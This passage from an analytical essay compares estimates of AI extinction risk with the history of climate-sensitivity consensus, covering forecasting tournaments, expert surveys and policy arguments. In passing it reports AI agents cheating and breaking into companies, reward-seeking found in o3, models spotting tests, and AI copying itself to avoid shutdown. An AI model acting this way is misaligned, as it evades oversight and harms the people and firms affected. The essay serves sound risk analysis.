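| Arrival of a much more capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
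| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions (none so far) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | Incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

(The geometric average for AI systems is the higher of the two because he replaced zeros when calculating it.)

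The ordinary averages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,200. A person who compares AI with the arrival of humans among other animals will therefore be far more worried than one who compares it with an asteroid, before either considers any facts about AI.

Even within one class the judgement calls are large. About half of the world's species of very large animals went extinct after humans reached them, which gives 50%. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over all eight gives:

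50% / 8 = 6.25%

Averaging over every primate species would give a far smaller figure. More data on gorillas cannot settle whether they belong in a class of "relatively superintelligent" species.

Inventions raise a similar problem. No invention has wiped out humanity, but a short run of luck can't prove that the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that in effect adds half an extinction to the record:

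chance of extinction = 0.5 / (number of threatening inventions + 1)

This gives 6% with seven inventions and 0.6% with 81, close to the two ends of his range for this class. The estimate depends on which inventions someone considers threatening.

To combine the classes, he can take the arithmetic mean of everything, which is about 4%, or the geometric mean, which is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. Statisticians can argue about which is better, but a climate scientist would not expect the same switch to lower an estimate of ECS by a factor of a hundred.

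The history of inventions gives something like a limit. If each of 81 threatening inventions had carried a risk of extinction above 5.5%, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. With only seven inventions, the limit rises to 49%. Both limits assume that AI is a typical threatening invention, which anyone with a very high estimate of its risk would deny. The history also couldn't include an invention that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

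Freitas-Groff also tried something like the asteroid method, extrapolating from recorded AI incidents to one that kills everybody. He describes the fit as tenuous and poor. Unlike small and large asteroids, a misdirected car and a world-ending AI do not lie on the same curve.

He gives the most weight to the species class, partly because most arguments about superhuman AI are about intelligence and so should apply to intelligent animals too. That is a good reason to examine the class, but it also makes the class less independent, because the cases are selected using the argument that intelligence brings power and then appear to support it. His 50-year figure also includes a forecast about AI, since he assumes that superhuman AI will act faster than humans did and adjusts the animal record to match.

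Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers his numbers as a starting point. They seem most useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach a given answer. The ice age and the Pliocene worked better as limits because scientists could measure how those climates differed from today's and correct for the differences. No comparable measurement lets us use the mammoth's extinction to estimate the risk to humanity.

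### Few minds changed

The largest attempt to forecast the risk directly was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

| Group | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above |
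|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The groups' median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the spread within each group is even wider. The organisers concluded that few participants had changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded people partly for predicting other participants' answers. This can work if the best way to predict those answers is to think hard about the question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it works less well once the medians are public, because the easiest guess is then the previous tournament's median. Later tournaments might therefore produce a narrower range without any new evidence. Climate scientists faced the same suspicion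 about their 1.5–4.5°C range for climate sensitivity. The 2022 participants could already anchor on earlier estimates, because their background reading listed seven forecasts and surveys of AI risk, four of which gave a figure of 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in 2023 with a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well.

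The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion didn't account for all of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups agreed more closely on some other questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They differed mainly about the speed of change. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was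 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The definition of existential catastrophe probably exaggerated the disagreement a little. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under a million or the world economy tiny for a million years. It excluded a world in which AI ruled over billions of people, which some people who fear AI consider more likely than extinction.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about speed because they used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

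The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. An answer can't do much to reconcile people who both expected it, or who draw different conclusions from it.

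### Does accuracy track worry?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
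| Score on a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the people who worried more were right. Experts were further off on some climate technologies. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Neither group beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

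The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The defenders proposed that credibility on short-term questions should help to settle the long-term one, but so far it has not.

Thirty-eight questions, many of them about energy or weapons, are a weak test, and a link between accuracy on AI questions and worry about AI might still appear when more questions are resolved in 2030. More encouragingly, the median forecast did clearly better than the typical individual. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, so Shendruk's claim that combining baseless numbers yields another baseless number is too sweeping. But combining can't cancel an error that everybody shares. The outcome eventually reveals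 such an error on short-term questions, but there has been no outcome that could reveal one in forecasts of extinction.

### The newest surveys

The institute now questions a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June. It asked for the chance that AI would directly kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The medians for experts were:

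| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking experts separately about slow and rapid AI progress is an improvement, because people who disagree about the pace can still compare answers. The questions take that pace as given, just as ECS takes a rise in carbon dioxide as given. Experts judged a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Those who gave reasons mostly said that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt.

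Superforecasters no longer seem more optimistic than experts on every question. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026 superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance to society about twice as much as experts did. The two groups' estimates are now almost the same. Watching AI improve seems to have changed superforecasters' views more than months of argument did, but the change was in how much they expect AI to matter, which is a different question from whether it will kill people.

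Some of these questions also require people to forecast one another's judgments. For example, the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence predicts when more than half of its own members will agree that it exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it described a forecast of this kind.

The study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, at the University of Queensland and MIT, produced much higher estimates, though its definition of catastrophe includes an event with a million deaths. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, falling to 12% with cost-effective safeguards. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, and all 24 at least a 5% chance with them.

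What do 24 risks of 5% add up to? If they were independent, the chance that at least one happens by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.95^24 = 71%

If the same few disasters lie behind all of these risks, the total could be not much more than the 12% for the largest. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the total, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Even if everyone agreed on the probability of each risk, the total could differ sixfold depending on how the risks are related.

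The survey's estimates are probably higher because experts could nominate themselves and rated only the risks they specialised in. Of the 826 people whom the researchers could track from invitation to answer, 20% completed the survey. Experts shared their reasoning between rounds, which helps to remove misunderstandings but makes their 272 answers weaker evidence than 272 independent opinions. Most agreed that harm would be substantial, but they still disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe.

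Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates of the probability of 800 million deaths by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These results neither confirm nor contradict the 21.5% figure because, unlike with asteroids, nobody knows how quickly the probability should fall as the death toll rises.

Researchers' views sometimes differ by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The interviews don't show whether company researchers know things that academics don't, or whether people who expect explosive growth choose to work where they think it will happen.

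People can also agree about policy without agreeing about the probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. One sceptic in the 2023 project considered even a 1% risk high, so this majority could include people whose estimates differ fortyfold.

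### How much does agreement add?

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the extinction question from the survey of AI authors. The models typically answered about 10%, and almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

Few people would treat this as 241 pieces of evidence, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include the published estimates and the arguments for them. Human experts have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they have read many of the same books and papers. Several of the studies also had support from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. It funded the 2023 project, its staff helped to recruit the worried participants, and it hosts Freitas-Groff's paper on its website. The funding didn't dictate the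 results, since the same project produced the sceptics' 0.12%, but it may have influenced who represented the worried side.

The rule for combining evidence about ECS shows how much independence could matter here. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to about 20% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by roughly 200. Suppose theory, experiments and analogies each provide evidence that is six times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If their errors are independent, they multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and the sceptic ends at about 21%. If all three depend on one argument, such as the claim that intelligent agents tend to seek power, they multiply the odds by only 6, and the sceptic ends at 0.7%.

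The factor of six is made up, and nobody has measured one. But people can roughly judge which kinds of evidence depend on each other.

| Pair | What they share | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and analogies with animals | The idea that intelligence brings power | Hardly |
| Theory and experiments | Theory suggests what to test for, but cannot fix the result | Largely |
| Experiments and real incidents | Some of the same models, companies and training methods | Partly |
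| Experiments and the history of inventions | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Forecasts and any of the others | Forecasters have already read the other evidence | No |

Theory and experiment are the most valuable pair of sources. Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking because theorists had predicted it, but the model could have ignored what its grader would reward. In the test of Olmo 3, the predicted change did not appear. Because such predictions can fail, testing them provides stronger evidence than another expert's agreement with the theory.

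Experiments and the history of inventions are the most clearly independent pair of sources, because their errors are separate. But experiments bear on whether AI systems misbehave, while past inventions bear on whether humanity survives new dangers. The two would be ideal to combine if both could be used to estimate the same quantity, as evidence from clouds and ice ages can for ECS.

Forecasts don't belong in the multiplication, because a forecaster who has studied the theory, the incidents and the animal analogy has already combined them. Including the forecast as well would count that evidence twice. Knutti and Hegerl gave the same warning about the opinions of climate experts. A forecast can still be a useful summary of the evidence, particularly for someone without time to read it.

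None of this rules out either extreme. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept every incident of 2026 and still expect society to contain the damage, and the record of asteroids and earlier inventions gives them no reason to reconsider. Someone who puts it at 95% can reply that no earlier invention could think, and that large mammals also had a good record of survival before humans came. The ice age counts against a sensitivity of 6°C because scientists can calculate how cold the world would have been at that sensitivity, and the traces suggest it wasn't that cold. To test estimates of AI risk in the same way, people would have to say what they should have observed by now if the risk were 95%, and what they should have observed if it were one in a million. The 2023 participants came closest to doing this, and the best question they found was expected to remove a twentieth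 of their disagreement.

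## Could agreement on AI risk form without these ingredients, and how fast?

Climate scientists agreed on a range for ECS before they had most of the evidence that now supports it. In 1979 nobody could point to a clear warming trend or say how much carbon dioxide the air had held during an ice age. Charney and colleagues also lacked cloud observations detailed enough to check their models properly. Perhaps AI researchers could also agree on risk with little data.

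| | Climate sensitivity in 1979 | AI catastrophe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Warming after a doubling, whatever the date | No agreed quantity |
| Tested theory | Forcing, with methods checked in the laboratory | Scaling laws, which barely bear on harm |
| Separate calculations | Two independently built models | Few, and many rest on the same arguments |
| Direction of the answer | Every model run showed appreciable warming | Estimates from near zero to above 90% |
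| Visible signal | None that anyone could distinguish | Break-ins and cheating by AI agents |
| Access to evidence | One of five model runs published | Companies choose much of what outsiders see |

AI researchers have more direct observations than the 1979 group had, but they lack a narrow question and a tested theory that connects it to the harm.

The 1979 group also started from much agreement. According to the report's foreword, earlier studies had already concluded that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. The group had to decide how much warming to expect, and it could dismiss negligible warming because no model predicted it. An equivalent AI panel would first have to argue about whether there was a serious danger.

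### Eighty years or twelve?

Ajeya Cotra is more hopeful. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, subtitled "Will we agree about AI risks in time?", she compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even though they might be informative. Scientists similarly set aside plausible arguments they can't check. This makes science slower than the most far-sighted individuals, but it lets people with very different starting assumptions agree on the strongest evidence. Her example of the delay is Arrhenius, who published his estimate about 80 years before there was anything like a scientific consensus on warming.

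Cotra doubts that the evidence on AI will ever be nearly as robust as the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet or that tobacco causes lung cancer. She still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing firmly enough, and early enough, to justify serious technical standards. Researchers can now experiment on existing AI agents, much of the basic work has yet to be done, and each new model leads more researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Rapid progress in AI might therefore speed up agreement.

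Her figure of 80 years covers two very different periods.

| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius estimates the warming | 1896 | – |
| Manabe and Wetherald publish a calculation that specialists find plausible | 1967 | 71 |
| Charney's group agrees on a range | 1979 | 12 |
| The IPCC adopts the range | 1990 | 11 |
| The IPCC lowers the top of the range | 2021 | 31 |

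For most of the 80 years, no one had a credible method for estimating climate sensitivity. Once scientists had one, they took only 12 years to agree on a rough range and another 42 to narrow its upper end.

AI risk may have had its own version of the long first period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, traces the worry about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who all raised it in the 1950s or 1960s. AI risk still lacks a counterpart to the 1967 calculation, and nobody can say when one will arrive.

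Some evidence supports Cotra's view that agreement can form quickly. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that experts contributing to an interim version of the same assessment disagreed even about what AI could do at the time. By February 2026, the contributors largely agreed that capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated. This agreement took less than two years to form, but it was about capabilities, which people can test directly. The contributors still disagree about extreme risks, as they did in Computer Weekly's 2024 report.

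Faster AI could also make agreement harder. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, warn that more research does not necessarily mean more progress. They note that early predictions about how a new technology will affect an old institution are often badly wrong. The Catholic Church, for instance, welcomed the printing press, expecting printed Bibles to strengthen its authority.

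Evidence about AI also goes out of date while experts are still discussing it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. If their next edition appears in February 2027, 14 months after that cut-off, the tasks will by then have become longer by a factor of:

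2^(14/7) = 4 at the slower rate

2^(14/4) = 11 at the faster rate

The eight years between the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports would allow almost 14 doublings even at the slower rate. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that AI needs much quicker reporting than older scientific panels provide. The IPCC is slow partly because 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio's writers fully controlled their text, which is faster, but no government has had to accept their wording. The UN panel also controls its own text and plans updates during the year, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

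### Is disagreement itself a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, see the lack of consensus as a bad sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine works. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that helped start the current AI boom, yet Hinton and Bengio warn loudly about superintelligence while LeCun dismisses the danger.

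Immaturity in a scientific field is usually reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear weapon, which requires a detailed understanding of how it works. AI developers, however, keep training more capable systems without understanding their inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists growing larger and larger bombs while still disagreeing about why they explode.

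Climate history supports part of this argument. People could burn coal without understanding clouds, so they were changing the atmosphere long before they could calculate the result. Confusion about clouds in 1979 was no reason to expect a harmless outcome, and confusion about AI isn't one either.

Disagreement among experts is poor evidence that the danger is high. Suppose experts in a field this young would be divided nine times out of ten, whether the technology were deadly or harmless. Seeing them divided should then leave the odds unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and say only that it fits an immature field better than a mature one. That seems right, but the field's immaturity is also a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, since the arguments for disaster come from the same field.

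Their other comparison is weaker. They estimate that roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That is mostly a judgement about what such a war would do if it happened. AI experts might agree nearly as much about what would follow if a hostile system far more capable than any human escaped all control. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would be hostile.

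### Waiting for better evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticises acting too far ahead of the evidence, although his own estimate of the risk is high. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked. He writes that by 2025–2026, many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities rather than its risks.

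Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* describes Amodei's alternative, in which lawmakers would first make companies disclose more, then use what they learn to write binding rules, such as mandatory testing. He fears that overly prescriptive laws would turn into "safety theater". Narayanan and Kapoor are stricter, arguing that governments shouldn't restrict people on the basis of a probability nobody can justify to them. Cotra disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy with the principle. She suspects that if governments relaxed the demand for scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

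Transformer objects that there may be too little time, since governments move slowly and Amodei thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away. New York's RAISE Act, one of the two laws he offers as a starting point, takes effect only in January 2027.

The climate record shows what waiting can cost. Charney's group warned that the ocean might hide the warming until a good deal more was unavoidable. Between 1979 and 2018 carbon dioxide rose from 334 to 408 parts per million, which is 0.29 of a doubling. If the concentration never falls, at 3°C per doubling that rise alone will eventually add:

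0.29 × 3 = 0.9°C

Anyone who held off acting until scientists lowered the top of the climate sensitivity range would have waited 42 years. But a lack of scientific agreement explains only part of the delay in acting. Scientists had agreed by 1979 that warming would be substantial, and the IPCC repeated the range in 1990, but emissions kept rising. A consensus on AI risk could be just as slow to change what people do.

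Waiting a year should teach people more about AI than it did about the climate. The temperature in 1980 added almost nothing to what Charney's group knew, while 2026 brought dozens of documented incidents and several revealing experiments. This is the best argument for patience, but the danger may not become apparent in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

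The 1979 group could explain why the warming wasn't visible yet, and later measurements found the missing heat in the ocean. People who expect AI systems to stop behaving well once they are powerful enough need a similar explanation that others can check. The experiment on OpenAI's o3, which exposed a motive that ordinary testing would have missed, is an early attempt to provide one.

How much agreement a policy needs depends on how much it costs. A simple formula gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a policy is worthwhile:

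break-even probability = cost / (loss in a catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a policy removes a tenth of the risk and costs 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy. It breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. In the 2023 project on AI disagreement, the worried group's final median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so the two groups would disagree about this policy. A technical standard that removes the same share of the risk for a hundredth of the cost breaks even at 0.01%, and both groups should support it.

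Cotra could therefore be right that agreement on standards is within reach, even if the advocates of patience are right that agreement on something like a long halt to AI development is not. The calculation assumes that both sides expect the policy to work. But Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so for them no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

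### A number that sticks

An early agreement might also last for the wrong reasons, as the range of 1.5–4.5°C may have done. Figures for AI are already circulating widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views in September, and that millions of people learned that experts put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Charney's group could settle on a range in a week with little public attention, whereas an AI panel would be choosing among numbers that many of its members had already defended in public.

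If such a panel announced a range of 1–20%, policymakers would want to use it, and people could keep quoting it even as the event or deadline it referred to changed. The meaning of the ECS range changed in similar ways, but this did little harm because the range was roughly right, and because ice cores, satellites and decades of warming could have shown if it was wrong. A range for AI catastrophe could last just as long with no evidence to correct it.

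Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control, which they call a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. That leaves policymakers without a shared figure to plan around, but for now this seems better than giving them one that looks more reliable than it is.

### What experts already agree on

More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio's assessment, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Hinton, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, and Narayanan. Kapoor was one of the writers. The contributors report a "high degree of convergence" on the core findings, but not on what will happen next.

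| Subject | What the assessment states jointly | Where experts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | They are improving faster than many experts anticipated | Whether progress will stall, continue or accelerate by 2030 |
| Evidence of risk | It has grown substantially for several risks | How severe the risks may become |
| Safeguards | They are improving but insufficient | Whether they will be adequate for later systems |
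| Loss of control | Current systems can't cause it, but relevant abilities are improving | Whether it is implausible or likely enough to need attention now |

People disagree about loss of control because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. According to the assessment, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would scale up into a loss of control. Agreeing on this is useful because it gives sceptics and people who are worried the same questions to investigate.

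The list of names is weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem. The assessment carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including its chair, and the government nominees gave only technical feedback. Parts of it also soon became outdated. It describes the most worrying behaviour as seen mainly in laboratories, but within six months OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing break-ins at real companies.

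The United Nations panel, whose 40 members come from every region, went somewhat further in July. It said that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The panel calls this a broad consensus and doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. It is not fully independent of the earlier assessment, because Bengio chaired that assessment and co-chairs the panel, and at least two more people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both.

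Other agreements do not address the size of the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed an international meeting in May, lists the most important research problems. People can agree on such a list while holding very different views about the danger, much as scientists who disagreed about ECS all wanted better measurements of clouds.

AI companies have made a joint statement of their own, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces on his website. Its signatories include people at Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They see a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and say society may need the option to buy time. They don't say how large the risk is. They also say every company and country is under intense pressure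 not to slow down alone, so even complete agreement among them about the danger might not slow development.
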